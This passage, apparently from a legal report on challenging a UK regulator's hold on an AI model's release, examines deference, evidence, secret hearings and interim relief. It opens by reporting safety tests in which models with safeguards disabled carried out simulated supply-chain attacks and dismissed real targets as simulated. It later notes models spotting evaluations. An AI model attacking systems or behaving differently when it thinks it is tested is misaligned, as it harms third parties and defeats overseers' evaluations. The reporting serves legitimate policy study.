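UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI tested the model before its release and switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated, so OpenAI could argue that the model would not do the same thing to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still want testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had also described its targets in July as simulated when they were real.

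### Deference to scientific predictions

In the case of Nigel Mott, the salmon fisherman on the Severn, the Environment Agency relied on a University of Exeter report about which rivers the estuary's salmon came from. Mott commissioned a rival report from a professor at the University of Auckland but still lost the scientific argument.

The High Court judge had sided with Mott, but the Court of Appeal thought he should not have analysed the reliability of the evidence himself. According to the law firm HCR Law, the Court of Appeal said a court should be "very slow" to call an expert decision-maker's scientific conclusion perverse, and noted that the assessments were partly predictions. Langley, then a trainee solicitor at Fieldfisher, concluded from the ruling that judges must also be careful about rejecting expert advice without independent expert evidence.

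A developer would therefore have a better chance of success challenging the regulator's reasoning than its conclusion. Suppose the regulator's own testers had warned that the model seemed to recognise the February tests, and nobody who approved the hold had considered the warning. A judge could identify that failure without deciding which experts were right. If the regulator had considered the warning and explained why it still trusted the tests, the developer would probably lose.

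### Deference on national security

Judges defer to ministers even more on national security. Shamima Begum left London for Syria at 15 to join Islamic State, and in 2019 the Home Secretary removed her British citizenship. She could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which can hear secret evidence. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal had been wrong to prefer its own assessment of national security to the Home Secretary's. It reasoned that ministers have access to expert advice that courts lack, and that they answer to Parliament for their decisions.

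Only the first reason would clearly apply to an independent AI regulator. A minister who personally imposed a hold on advice from the intelligence agencies could rely on both, so the hold would be easier to defend, although people might trust it less.

Parliament had given Begum a right of "appeal", but the Supreme Court held that the Commission should still review the Home Secretary's judgement about national security on much the same principles as a judicial review. If Parliament wanted a tribunal to reassess the danger from an AI model, the statute would therefore need wording like the Competition Act's "on the merits".

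The standard of proof is also easier for the government. In 2001, in the deportation case of an imam, Shafiq Ur Rehman, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary did not have to prove that future harm was more likely than not. The Home Secretary had to prove past events, but could judge the danger from all the material. In a case about a hold, the regulator might have to prove that the model produced a particular answer in February, and then persuade the court only that it had reasonably judged what a criminal could do with that answer.

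### How proportionality changes the inquiry

Mott won in the end because there was no evidence that the Agency had meaningfully considered the effect on his livelihood, a finding by the High Court judge that the UK Supreme Court quotes in *R v Environment Agency* (2018). The Agency had based every fishery's limit on the lowest catch that any of them had recorded in ten years. People who fished as a hobby might hardly notice the limit, so the burden fell mainly on Mott. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains that the question was whether the effect on this particular claimant was excessive.

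The barristers' chambers 11KBW points out that courts should still give weight to an authority's view of the fair balance if the authority properly considered that balance. An AI regulator should therefore write down how a 90-day hold would harm the developer and why a shorter one would not work. Judges would then be much less likely to replace the regulator's assessment with their own.

Proportionality also applies to national security decisions. The Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case partly because it could not adequately explain why it had singled out one Iranian bank when others posed a similar risk. A developer could use the same argument if the regulator held back its model while a rival's model with similar scores stayed on sale. The regulator would need a reason for the difference, such as better safeguards on the rival's model.

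### Evidence in judicial review and in a merits appeal

Judicial review mostly happens on paper. Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, the parties do not automatically have to exchange all their relevant documents, but the public body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully and honestly how it reached its decision, including the facts that hurt its case. In a 1986 case about a student's grant, a Court of Appeal judge said that public bodies should litigate with "all the cards face upwards on the table". In a case about a hold, the public body would have to reveal that an earlier test run had produced a much lower score, or that a senior tester had disagreed with the decision.

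A public body often meets its duty of candour by summarising its documents in a witness statement. The judge can order it to produce the documents themselves, and the House of Lords said in 2006 that such an order was more likely to be necessary when the case depended on proportionality. Claimants must be candid too, so a developer could not show the court only its good test results.

Expert evidence has a much smaller role. In 2018, when the Law Society challenged cuts to legal aid fees, the High Court explained that expert evidence is rarely relevant because the court is not deciding whether the decision was right. An expert may explain the technical background, or point out a mistake that a judge would miss but nobody could dispute once it was explained, such as reading a score on the wrong scale. An expert's opinion that the tests were badly designed adds much less, because competent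 experts can disagree.

In a merits appeal, barristers would cross-examine the experts and might draw their questions from AISI's October results. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident for seven models and found that six often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and behaviour. A barrister would ask why the regulator had relied on one question rather than the other. A transcript in which the model promised to behave would do little to help the developer's case.

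Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and have no clear way to verify it. A tribunal could question the testers about that and then decide how much weight to give the results. In judicial review, a judge would probably ask only whether the regulator knew about the weakness and had a rational answer to it.

### Tests run after the hold begins

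Suppose the developer in the invented example adds a safeguard and retests the model on 18 March, in the third week of the hold. The score drops sharply, and the developer wants the court or tribunal to consider the new result.

The best guide to what an appeal tribunal could do is Chevron's appeal against a health and safety notice. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, an inspector who thinks an activity risks serious injury can issue a prohibition notice, which orders a company to stop the activity until it has fixed the problem. In April 2013, inspectors visited Chevron's offshore installation in the North Sea and decided that corrosion had made the stairs to the helicopter deck unsafe. Chevron appealed against the resulting notice and had the metal tested that summer. Apart from a panel that an inspector had hit with a fire axe to see how corroded it was, all of the metal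 passed the British Standard strength test.

The employment tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with changes, based only on what the inspectors could have known in April, but it cancelled the notice after considering the new tests. The Court of Appeal in England had ruled in another case that tribunals should ignore such later evidence, because inspectors have to act on what they know. The Supreme Court disagreed in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). Lady Black held that the tribunal had to decide whether the stairs were dangerous when the inspector served the notice, and could use later evidence to find out.

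She did not think this would make inspectors timid. A later test showing there was no danger does not discredit an inspector who had to act quickly, and inspectors might act more readily if they knew that a tribunal could correct the result. The notice also gave immediate protection, because a company that disobeyed it committed a crime even if the tribunal later cancelled the notice.

The Chevron approach would help the developer if it retested the February version of its model and showed that the original score was wrong. It would not help with the new safeguard, because a better result on 18 March, after the developer has changed the model, is weak evidence about whether the model was dangerous in February.

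| New evidence | Judicial review | Appeal on the risk when the hold began | Appeal on the risk today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A retest of the February version gives a low score | Usually irrelevant, unless it reveals a mistake nobody can dispute | The tribunal can consider it and cancel the hold | The tribunal can consider it |
| A new safeguard brings the score down | The developer must ask the regulator for a fresh decision | The developer must ask the regulator for a fresh decision | The tribunal can consider it and end the hold |

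An Upper Tribunal appeal modelled on the Online Safety Act would follow the judicial review column. A CAT appeal could fit either of the other two columns, depending on how Parliament worded it. In a judicial review on Human Rights Act grounds, the judge might have somewhat more room to consider later evidence, because the court must decide for itself whether an interference with a right is proportionate.

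If the regulator rejected the new result, the developer could challenge that refusal as a fresh decision, but it might need to bring a new claim. In 2020, in a challenge to the coronavirus lockdown rules, the Court of Appeal discouraged "rolling" judicial reviews, in which a claimant keeps changing its case to address new decisions. A developer that improved its model every fortnight could easily end up doing this.

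Sending the developer back to the regulator is reasonable if the regulator answers quickly. Lady Black was influenced by the fact that an inspector could not withdraw an immediate notice, so the company could escape it only by appealing. An AI statute could avoid this problem by letting the regulator lift a hold at any time and requiring it to respond to a retest within, say, seven days. It could also copy the 1974 Act and end the hold automatically once the developer had fixed the problem, but somebody would have to decide whether the safeguard worked. That is harder than checking a new staircase, and a developer that judged its own safeguards would have a conflict of interest.

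The regulator would have good reason to run the retest itself. A lower score might reflect a better safeguard, or a model that had become better at spotting the test. More realistic tests would make the second explanation less likely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set-up that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. New scenarios would also stop the developer from training the model to pass questions it had already seen.

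### Trade secrets

When AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident together, they had to protect sensitive material, so they let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. Courts use a similar arrangement called a confidentiality ring. Only named people can read the protected documents, and they promise the court not to share them or use them for anything outside the case. Members are usually outside lawyers and independent experts, although a ring can include a few of the company's own staff.

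The CAT routinely uses these rings because competitors often take part in the same case. The Administrative Court, the Upper Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal can make similar arrangements. In a case about a hold, a ring could protect the design of the developer's safeguards from a rival or campaign group that had joined the case. It could also protect the regulator's test questions from the developer's engineers, who might otherwise use them to train the model.

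A confidentiality ring might prevent the outside expert from discussing a strange test result with the one engineer who could explain it. A judge would therefore want a reason for each restriction, and the developer would still need to know the substance of the case against it. The parties could often solve the problem by showing the engineer the score and the model's answer but not the exact question.

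A confidentiality ring is rarely suitable for classified material. In 2012 the High Court refused to order the government to show national security documents to a claimant's lawyers through one, even though the lawyers would have promised to keep the documents secret.

### Closed material procedures

Courts once had to exclude a classified document if the judge accepted that disclosing it would harm the public interest, so neither side could use it. In 2011 the government asked the Supreme Court to let judges hear secret evidence in a claim by former Guantanamo Bay detainees, but the court held that judges could not introduce such a procedure at an ordinary civil trial without Parliament's authority. Parliament gave that authority in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

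The government or any party can ask the court to allow closed material, or the judge can raise the question. The judge must be satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that could damage national security, and that a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The government then applies to withhold particular documents, and the judge must allow this if disclosing them would damage national security.

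The developer and its lawyers leave the room while the judge hears the secret evidence. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, stays to represent the developer's interests. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more, question witnesses and challenge the secret evidence. But after reading that evidence, the advocate can communicate with the developer only under strict controls and normally needs the court's permission to discuss the case. The judge may write both an open judgment and a secret one.

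The 2013 Act applies to civil cases in the High Court, the Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court and Scotland's Court of Session. It does not cover the tribunals, whose powers differ.

| Where the developer goes | Confidentiality ring | Closed evidence on national security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative Court | Available | Available under the 2013 Act |
| Upper Tribunal | Available | Available under the tribunal's own rules |
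| First-tier Tribunal | Available | Available under the tribunal's own rules |
| CAT | Available and common | Not available under the 2013 Act |

The rules of the Upper Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal let them consider documents that one party cannot see, but do not guarantee a special advocate. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) can sit in private, which keeps out the public but not the developer. If Parliament sent holds to the CAT, the AI statute should give it a closed procedure. Otherwise the regulator might have to choose between disclosing intelligence and defending the hold without it.

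#### What the developer must be told

Under the 2013 Act, the judge must consider ordering a summary of the closed evidence. The summary cannot include anything that would damage national security, so the developer could learn almost nothing from it. But the Act also provides that it does not require a court to breach the right to a fair hearing.

That right sometimes guarantees a minimum level of disclosure. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted where he could go and whom he could meet, had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate useful instructions. In 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the same standard when Bank Mellat challenged later Treasury restrictions on its business. But in 2011 the Supreme Court had held that an immigration officer who brought a discrimination claim after losing his security clearance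 was not entitled to that much disclosure.

A developer subject to a hold seems closer to Bank Mellat's position than to the immigration officer's, because the state would be directly restricting its business. It could probably insist on knowing which dangerous ability the regulator thought the model had, roughly how the model performed and why the regulator considered the safeguards inadequate, but it could not insist on knowing an informant's identity or the details of a planned attack. If the government refused to provide the necessary summary, the judge could stop the regulator from relying on the evidence, and the hold might then fail.

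The developer would at least know that the hold existed. Ministers' August proposals on risky suppliers did not require anyone to send a supplier a copy of the order against it, according to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026).

#### Can a closed hearing be fair?

In the 2011 Guantanamo case, Lord Kerr warned that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead". That year more than 50 special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair. They could not discuss the secret evidence with the people they represented, and in practice they found it very difficult to call their own experts. Both problems would be serious in a dispute about a model. A special advocate might read that the model had produced a dangerous chemical recipe and miss a wrong step that a chemist at the developer might notice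 quickly.

Supporters of the procedure reply that the alternatives can be worse. If the judge excludes the secret evidence, the court rules without documents that may be decisive, including some that might help the developer. The regulator might also withdraw a justified hold to protect an intelligence source. In a closed hearing, an independent judge at least reads the evidence, and a special advocate can challenge it.

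The reply is persuasive for intelligence about who wants to misuse a model, because the developer would probably know little about them anyway. It is much weaker for tests of the developer's own model, since the developer's engineers may be the people best able to spot a mistake. A judge could hear the intelligence in a closed session and limit most of the test results to a confidentiality ring, where an independent expert could check them on the developer's behalf. This would be much easier if the regulator kept its test reports separate from its intelligence reports from the start.

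## Would a hold stay in force while it is being challenged?

UK law has no general rule on whether a regulator's decision stays in force during an appeal. Each statute sets its own default. The default matters more for a hold than for most orders, because a 90-day hold could expire before any court rules on it.

### The statutory default

Section 167(3) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* pauses a service's extra duties while it appeals against being added to Ofcom's register. The service must still follow the rules that apply to services outside its category, and a service already on the register gets no pause while it appeals against Ofcom's refusal to remove it. Section 168, which covers enforcement decisions, provides no pause, so a company that appeals under it must comply in the meantime unless it gets interim relief.

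The Competition Act splits the decision, because an appeal suspends only the fine.

In health and safety law, whether an appeal suspends a notice depends on how dangerous the activity is. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, an appeal suspends an improvement notice, which gives a company time to put something right, but not a prohibition notice like the one Chevron received, unless the tribunal orders a suspension. Data protection law gives the regulator more discretion. An appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice from the Information Commissioner, but if the Commissioner declares the matter urgent and gives reasons, the company may have only 24 hours to comply. The company can ask a court to set the declaration aside.

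These rules would put the developer in the invented example in very different positions.

| If the AI statute copied | The 90-day hold during the appeal | The £200 million fine during the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online Safety Act, section 167(3) | Paused, so the developer can launch on 1 March | Not covered |
| Online Safety Act, section 168 | In force | Payable |
| Competition Act | In force unless the CAT suspends it | Suspended |
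| Prohibition notices | In force unless the tribunal suspends it | Not covered |
| Data protection enforcement | Paused unless the regulator declares it urgent | The regulator cannot collect it yet |

Copying section 167(3) would make a hold almost useless, because the developer could sell the model for the whole 90 days and the tribunal might then rule on an order that had already expired. The pause makes sense for Ofcom's register because the public can tolerate a large platform not meeting its extra duties for a few months.

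The opposite default, which keeps the hold in force throughout the challenge, is harsh on a developer with a good case. If the developer wins in June, it gets a favourable ruling about a hold that ended on 29 May. An AI regulator would probably declare every hold urgent, so the data protection model may not be the sensible compromise it appears to be. Under most of these rules, the developer's chance of launching on time would therefore depend on interim relief.

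### The test for interim relief

The usual test comes from a 1975 House of Lords decision about a product launch. American Cyanamid had a patent on absorbable surgical stitches and wanted to stop a rival, Ethicon, from selling its own version in Britain. The Lords granted an injunction until the trial and explained how judges should decide such requests.

The judge first asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried. This is a low bar, because the judge does not try to predict who will win. If damages would fully compensate the applicant for having to wait until trial, and the other side could pay them, the judge refuses the order. Otherwise, the judge asks whether the applicant could compensate the other side if the order turned out to be wrong. If damages would not be adequate for either side, the judge compares the harm from granting the order with the harm from refusing it (the "balance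 of convenience"). If the balance is roughly even, the judge usually leaves things as they are.

Lord Diplock added that delaying a new venture normally does less harm than interrupting an established business. A developer whose model had not yet gone on sale would therefore have a weaker claim than one whose model already had thousands of business customers.

The House of Lords adapted the test to public law in 1990, in its second Factortame ruling. Parliament's new rules for registering fishing boats had shut out many Spanish-owned vessels, and their owners said the rules broke European law. The Lords ordered the government not to enforce the rules against them while the case went on. But Lord Goff said the balance of convenience must include the public interest in enforcing the law. A court should not normally stop a public authority from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge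 looks strong enough to justify such an exceptional step.

A serious issue is therefore rarely enough to suspend a public measure. A judge might be somewhat more willing to suspend a hold on one company's model than an Act of Parliament, because the hold is a much smaller measure. The regulator would still argue that Parliament had given it the job of deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

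### Why damages rarely settle the matter

Courts decide many commercial applications for interim orders by asking whether damages would be an adequate remedy. That question would help little in a dispute about a hold, because public bodies rarely have to pay for losses from an unlawful decision. The owners in Factortame eventually got damages, but under a rule of European law that Parliament removed after Brexit.

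If the court wrongly lifts the hold, the regulator itself loses no money, but someone may use the model to harm other people, most of whom will have no part in the case.

An undertaking in damages is meant to protect the other side. The applicant promises the court that, if it gets an interim order and then loses the case, it will pay for the losses the order caused. Judges almost always require one in commercial cases. A frontier developer could easily afford to pay, but the promise would be hard to enforce. A hospital hit by a cyber attack, for example, would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model and that the attack would have failed without it.

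Undertakings are a much bigger obstacle for campaigners. In the 1990s the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) argued that the government had unlawfully left Lappel Bank, an area of mudflats in Kent, out of a protected site so that the port of Sheerness could expand. The House of Lords referred the legal question to the European Court in 1995 but refused to protect the mudflats in the meantime, because the RSPB would not promise to cover the losses from delay. The European Court ruled in the RSPB's favour in 1996, but by then the port had built on the mudflats.

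A safety group could face the same demand if the regulator had cleared a model and the group asked a court to keep it off the market. The developer would say that the group should undertake to cover its lost sales. Judges can waive the undertaking. Court rules now also give claimants in environmental cases some protection against unaffordable terms, but those rules would not normally cover a case about an AI model.

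### The tests in the tribunals

Rule 24 of the Competition Appeal Tribunal's rules lets the tribunal suspend all or part of a decision until it decides the appeal. It must consider how urgent the matter is, how refusing would affect the applicant and how suspending the decision would affect competition. An AI statute would need to add public safety to that list.

The Upper Tribunal's power to suspend decisions is less clear. Its rules expressly let it suspend decisions by other tribunals while it hears an appeal. They also let it suspend some decisions of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), if this would not prejudice the people the FCA was trying to protect or the smooth working of the market. An Ofcom decision does not easily fit either category. The Upper Tribunal could probably suspend one under its general powers, which resemble the High Court's, and would probably apply the High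 Court's test. Parliament could remove the doubt with one sentence of legislation, and the FCA test would be a good starting point.

| Where the developer goes | Can it get a suspension? | What the judge considers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative Court | Yes | American Cyanamid, with the public interest added |
| CAT | Yes, under rule 24 | Urgency, the effect on the applicant and the effect on competition |
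| Upper Tribunal | Probably | Probably the same as the High Court |
| First-tier Tribunal | Yes, under the existing cyber security rules | The rules set no detailed test |

#### Genzyme in the CAT

The fullest example of the CAT's approach is its *Judgment on Interim Relief* (2003), which applied an earlier version of the rule. Genzyme sold Cerezyme, in practice the only effective drug for about 180 British patients with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. Treatment cost the NHS about £100,000 a year per patient. Genzyme's price included delivery and nursing at home, whether or not Genzyme provided them. A rival home care company, Healthcare at Home, had to buy the drug at the full list price and the NHS reimbursed it only that price, so it earned almost nothing for looking after its patients.

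In March 2003 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a predecessor of the CMA, found that Genzyme had abused its dominant position. It ordered Genzyme to price the drug separately within 15 days. Genzyme asked the CAT to suspend the order.

Sir Christopher Bellamy, the CAT's president, thought American Cyanamid provided useful analogies but did not settle the matter. The OFT was acting for the public and did not have to give an undertaking in damages, and Scottish courts did not always apply the case in the same way. He drew on European competition cases instead and asked five questions:

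- Does the appeal raise arguments that need a closer look?
- Is the matter urgent?
- Would the applicant suffer serious and irreparable damage without a suspension?
- How would a suspension, or a refusal, affect competition and other people?
- Where does the balance lie?

The question about damage is the hardest for a rich company. Under the European cases, a financial loss, even one the company can never recover, counts as serious and irreparable damage only if it threatens the company's survival. Genzyme passed the test even though its survival was not in danger, because it would have had to reorganise its business and because the NHS might have refused to go back to the old prices even if Genzyme won.

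Bellamy then considered the risk to the OFT. Healthcare at Home had been losing money on Cerezyme for two years and might give up before the appeal ended. If it did, the OFT could win the case and still fail to get the competition it wanted. Interim relief exists partly to stop an appellant from winning too late to benefit, and Bellamy thought the tribunal should protect a regulator in the same way.

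He suspended the order on condition that Genzyme gave a discount on the drug supplied to Healthcare at Home. He set the discount at the lowest level he thought would keep the company in the market, partly because Genzyme would not get its money back if it won. The CAT later found that Genzyme had broken competition law, but it did not rule on the remedy until 29 September 2005 (Mondaq, 2005), more than two years after the temporary arrangements of May 2003.

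The CAT does not always suspend an order under appeal. In January 2017 it refused to suspend the CMA's order for Flynn to cut the price of phenytoin. Seventeen months later it set aside the CMA's finding of abuse, but Flynn had no obvious way to recover the lost income.

Genzyme's approach to conditions would help a developer. The CAT might not have the power to order a limited release to vetted customers, but the developer could offer one in return for a suspension of the hold. The reasoning on irreparable damage is less helpful. A developer that earned £10 billion a year could not say that a 90-day hold threatened its survival. It would have to show a lasting change in its position, for example that large customers were about to sign long contracts with a rival.

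### FTDI and the forced sale

The closest British precedent for a hold is the case of FTDI Holding, a Chinese-registered firm that bought 80.2% of the British chip designer Future Technology Devices International in December 2021. On 5 November 2024 ministers ordered it to sell the stake under the National Security and Investment Act because they feared the technology could go to China. FTDI Holding applied for judicial review on 3 December and asked the court to suspend the order.

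Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025) records that Lord Justice Singh and Mr Justice Chamberlain heard the case, the first request for interim relief under the Act. They refused the request on 7 February 2025. According to Linklaters, the judges accepted that damages would not fully make up for a forced sale. But they noted that the order affected the company's property, not anyone's liberty or privacy. Capacity's *High court orders Chinese firm to sell majority stake* quotes their conclusion that "the interests of national security must prevail".

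DWF's *UK High Court refuses first ever request for interim relief* (2025) concludes that a company will need something truly exceptional to get interim relief in this kind of case. That may be slightly too strong a conclusion to draw from one ruling, especially since the judges tried to reduce the harm to the investor. Linklaters reports that they expedited the full hearing and hoped to finish the case before any irrevocable step towards a sale.

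The full hearing took place from 6 to 9 May, according to Butcher in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. FTDI Holding lost, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*.

A developer would struggle to distinguish this case if the regulator relied on national security, because FTDI Holding faced a permanent loss and still failed, whereas a hold only delays a sale. The developer's best argument is that an expedited hearing would help it less. FTDI Holding could get a full hearing before it lost its shares, but a developer starts losing sales on the first day of a hold. FTDI Holding also waited five months between its claim and its full hearing, which is longer than a 90-day hold would last.

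### Ammori and the ban on Palestine Action

The courts can hear an application for interim relief very quickly. On 23 June 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that she would ban Palestine Action, a protest group that targeted military suppliers, as a terrorist organisation. Huda Ammori, one of its founders, sent her claim to the court on the evening of 27 June. According to a High Court press summary (2025), the Commons approved the ban on 2 July, the Lords approved it on 3 July, and Mr Justice Chamberlain heard her request to suspend it on 4 July.

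The judge refused to suspend the ban the same afternoon. The claim raised at least one serious issue, but he thought the public interest weighed against suspension. He considered the harm that would follow if he refused relief and Ammori later won (Middle East Eye, 2025). That evening she asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. The court refused (Carr, Lewis and Edis, 2025), and the ban took effect one minute after midnight.

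The Home Secretary wanted to rely on secret evidence, but the case moved so quickly that, as the High Court's interim ruling in *Ammori v SSHD* (2025) notes, there was no time for a closed material procedure. A second *Ammori v SSHD* (2025) ruling, from 30 July, records that the closed hearing took place on 16 July, after the ban had come into force. A judge deciding in late February whether to lift a hold on 1 March could face the same difficulty. Most judges would be reluctant to overrule people who had seen all the evidence when they had not seen the secret part themselves.

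The later history shows that an interim ruling reveals little about the final result. The full hearing ended on 2 December 2025, according to the High Court's *R (Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), and in February the judges found the ban unlawful. Chamberlain's refusal then looked harmful, because the ban had already applied for seven months. But on 15 June 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the ban was lawful and proportionate, as Solicitor News' *Palestine action proscription restored after Home Secretary wins appeal* (2026) reports. Five judges sat on the appeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* (2026).

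Ministers made the decisions in both Ammori and FTDI, and both Houses of Parliament had approved the ban in Ammori. An independent AI regulator would have less democratic backing, so a court might examine its claims of urgency more closely. If ministers had to approve each hold, that difference would largely disappear.

### Anthropic's two cases in the United States

Anthropic sought interim relief against the US government in two courts in 2026 and got opposite answers. The dispute was about military contracts, not the release of a model. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary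 of War, told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and his department formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to bring two cases because the department had used two statutes.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would breach its right to free speech. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total had already collapsed, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not recover such losses from it. Lin saw almost no harm to the government, because her order left it free to stop using Claude. US courts can make the applicant deposit money in case the order proves wrong, much like an undertaking in damages,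 and Lin set the sum at $100.

In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the label. They agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it had no way to recover its losses. They did not say who was likely to win, although US courts normally require a strong case, among other things, before granting such an order. They decided the request on the balance of harms. In their view, a suspension would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war, and that outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They did agree to hear the case quickly.

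The courts disagreed partly because they assessed the harm to each side differently. Lin counted the effect on the company's free speech as well as its lost contracts, whereas the Washington judges thought its interests were mainly financial. Lin also thought her order would not deprive the government of anything it could legitimately want, while the Washington judges thought a suspension would interfere directly with military operations.

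A request to lift a hold would be more like the Washington case, because granting it would allow the release that the regulator wanted to prevent. The developer would have a better chance if it could show that the regulator was punishing it, for instance if the hold followed a public argument about AI policy.

Each court's final ruling matched its interim one. Lin found for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August and made the injunction permanent. She refused the government's request to delay it for seven days, because the government had obeyed the interim order for more than five months without identifying any harm from it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). In Washington the judges ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, with one dissent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk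 label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably grant it.

Lin's reason for refusing a delay could cause trouble for an AI regulator. If a court lifted a hold and nothing bad happened for five months, the developer would say that the danger had never existed. That argument is fair for a common harm but weak for a rare disaster, because a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year would usually cause none in five months.

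### A worked balance of harms

English courts do not calculate the balance of convenience. A simple formula can still show why similar cases might end differently.

A judge can make two mistakes at the interim stage. One is to leave an unlawful hold in force, so that the developer loses money it cannot recover. The other is to lift a lawful hold and expose the public to an early release. Let p be the chance that the hold is unlawful, D the developer's unrecoverable loss, and U the expected public harm from early release. The formula favours relief if:

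p × D > (1 − p) × U

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a 40% chance of winning and would lose £60 million during the hold. The table compares two estimates of the public harm.

| | Expected public harm of £100 million | Expected public harm of £20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the hold, p × D | 0.4 × £60 million = £24 million | 0.4 × £60 million = £24 million |
| Lifting the hold, (1 − p) × U | 0.6 × £100 million = £60 million | 0.6 × £20 million = £12 million |
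| Result | The hold stays | The court lifts the hold |
| Chance of winning at which the two sides are equal | 62.5% | 25% |

The last row is U divided by the sum of D and U. The developer needs a better than 62.5% chance of winning if the expected public harm is £100 million, but a weak case with a 30% chance would be enough if the harm is £20 million.

The result depends heavily on U, which is also the hardest number to estimate. A 1% chance of a £10 billion disaster gives an expected harm of £100 million, while a 0.2% chance gives £20 million. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much about a new model, and a judge at the interim stage would have a few days and some written statements to choose between their estimates. The judge would probably accept the regulator's estimate unless it was plainly unreasonable, as the FTDI judges accepted the government's view of national security.

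The developer's loss is easier to measure, but a court might not give it full weight. Under the approach in Genzyme, £60 million would not be irreparable damage for a company with an income of £10 billion. The formula also gives a pound lost by the developer the same weight as a pound of public harm, which few judges would do.

The formula also assumes that an unlawful hold protects nobody, which is often wrong in judicial review. A hold might be unlawful because the regulator failed to disclose its test results, even though the model really is dangerous. Early release would then harm the public whoever won the case. Suppose the expected harm is £30 million. The formula counts only 60% of it, or £18 million, and favours lifting the hold. If the judge counted all £30 million, the hold would stay. This is less of a problem in a merits appeal, because the developer usually wins by showing that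 the model is safer than the regulator thought.

### What changes when the weights are public

Many developers keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on their own servers and sell access to the model. If a court lifts the hold on such a model and later decides that the hold was lawful, the developer can switch off access. The public harm is then mostly limited to what people did with the model while the hold was lifted.

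A developer cannot take back weights it has published, because people will have copied them to computers in other countries and some will have removed the safeguards. U therefore has to include years of later misuse. In the worked example, the expected harm might be £20 million if the developer sold access and £100 million if it published the weights. The model, the test results and the legal arguments would be the same, but the court would lift the hold in the first case and keep it in the second.

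Time also affects the two kinds of release differently. Halfway through the hold, the developer has about £30 million of sales left to lose. If it only sells access, the expected harm from early release may also have fallen by about half, because customers would have fewer days of early use, so the balance stays roughly the same. If it plans to publish the weights, the expected harm may hardly have fallen, so its case for interim relief gets weaker as the hold goes on.

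The formula leaves out the public benefits of open release. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly, and small companies can run it cheaply. A judge could count a delay to those benefits against the hold. But a mistaken hold would normally delay them by only 90 days, while a mistaken release would be permanent.

Bellamy's reasoning in Genzyme strongly supports the regulator here. He thought a tribunal should intervene if an appeal might otherwise make the regulator's decision useless in practice, and a hold would be useless once the model had been published. As a compromise, the court could let the developer sell monitored access while the case continued, provided it promised not to publish the weights and to withdraw the model if it lost. The developer might refuse if its business depended on open release, but the court would then have a good reason to keep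 the hold.

Even a very short suspension of a hold could have irreversible effects. Bellamy suspended the OFT's order at the end of the first hearing while the parties tried to agree terms, which did little harm because everyone could go back to the previous prices. A developer that got the same kind of suspension could publish its weights within minutes, before the regulator had found a judge to hear its appeal. Lin delayed her March order for seven days so that the government could go to a higher court. An English judge who decided to lift a hold on an open-weight model should also delay the order so that the regulator can appeal.

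## Should the regulator need a court order before it can hold back a model?

In the designs considered so far, the regulator acts first and the developer has to go to court to challenge the decision. Parliament could instead make the regulator persuade a judge before it holds back a model. Ofcom already needs a judge's approval for its most drastic online safety powers, and Anthropic has suggested a similar rule for AI models to the US Congress.

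### Ofcom's business disruption measures

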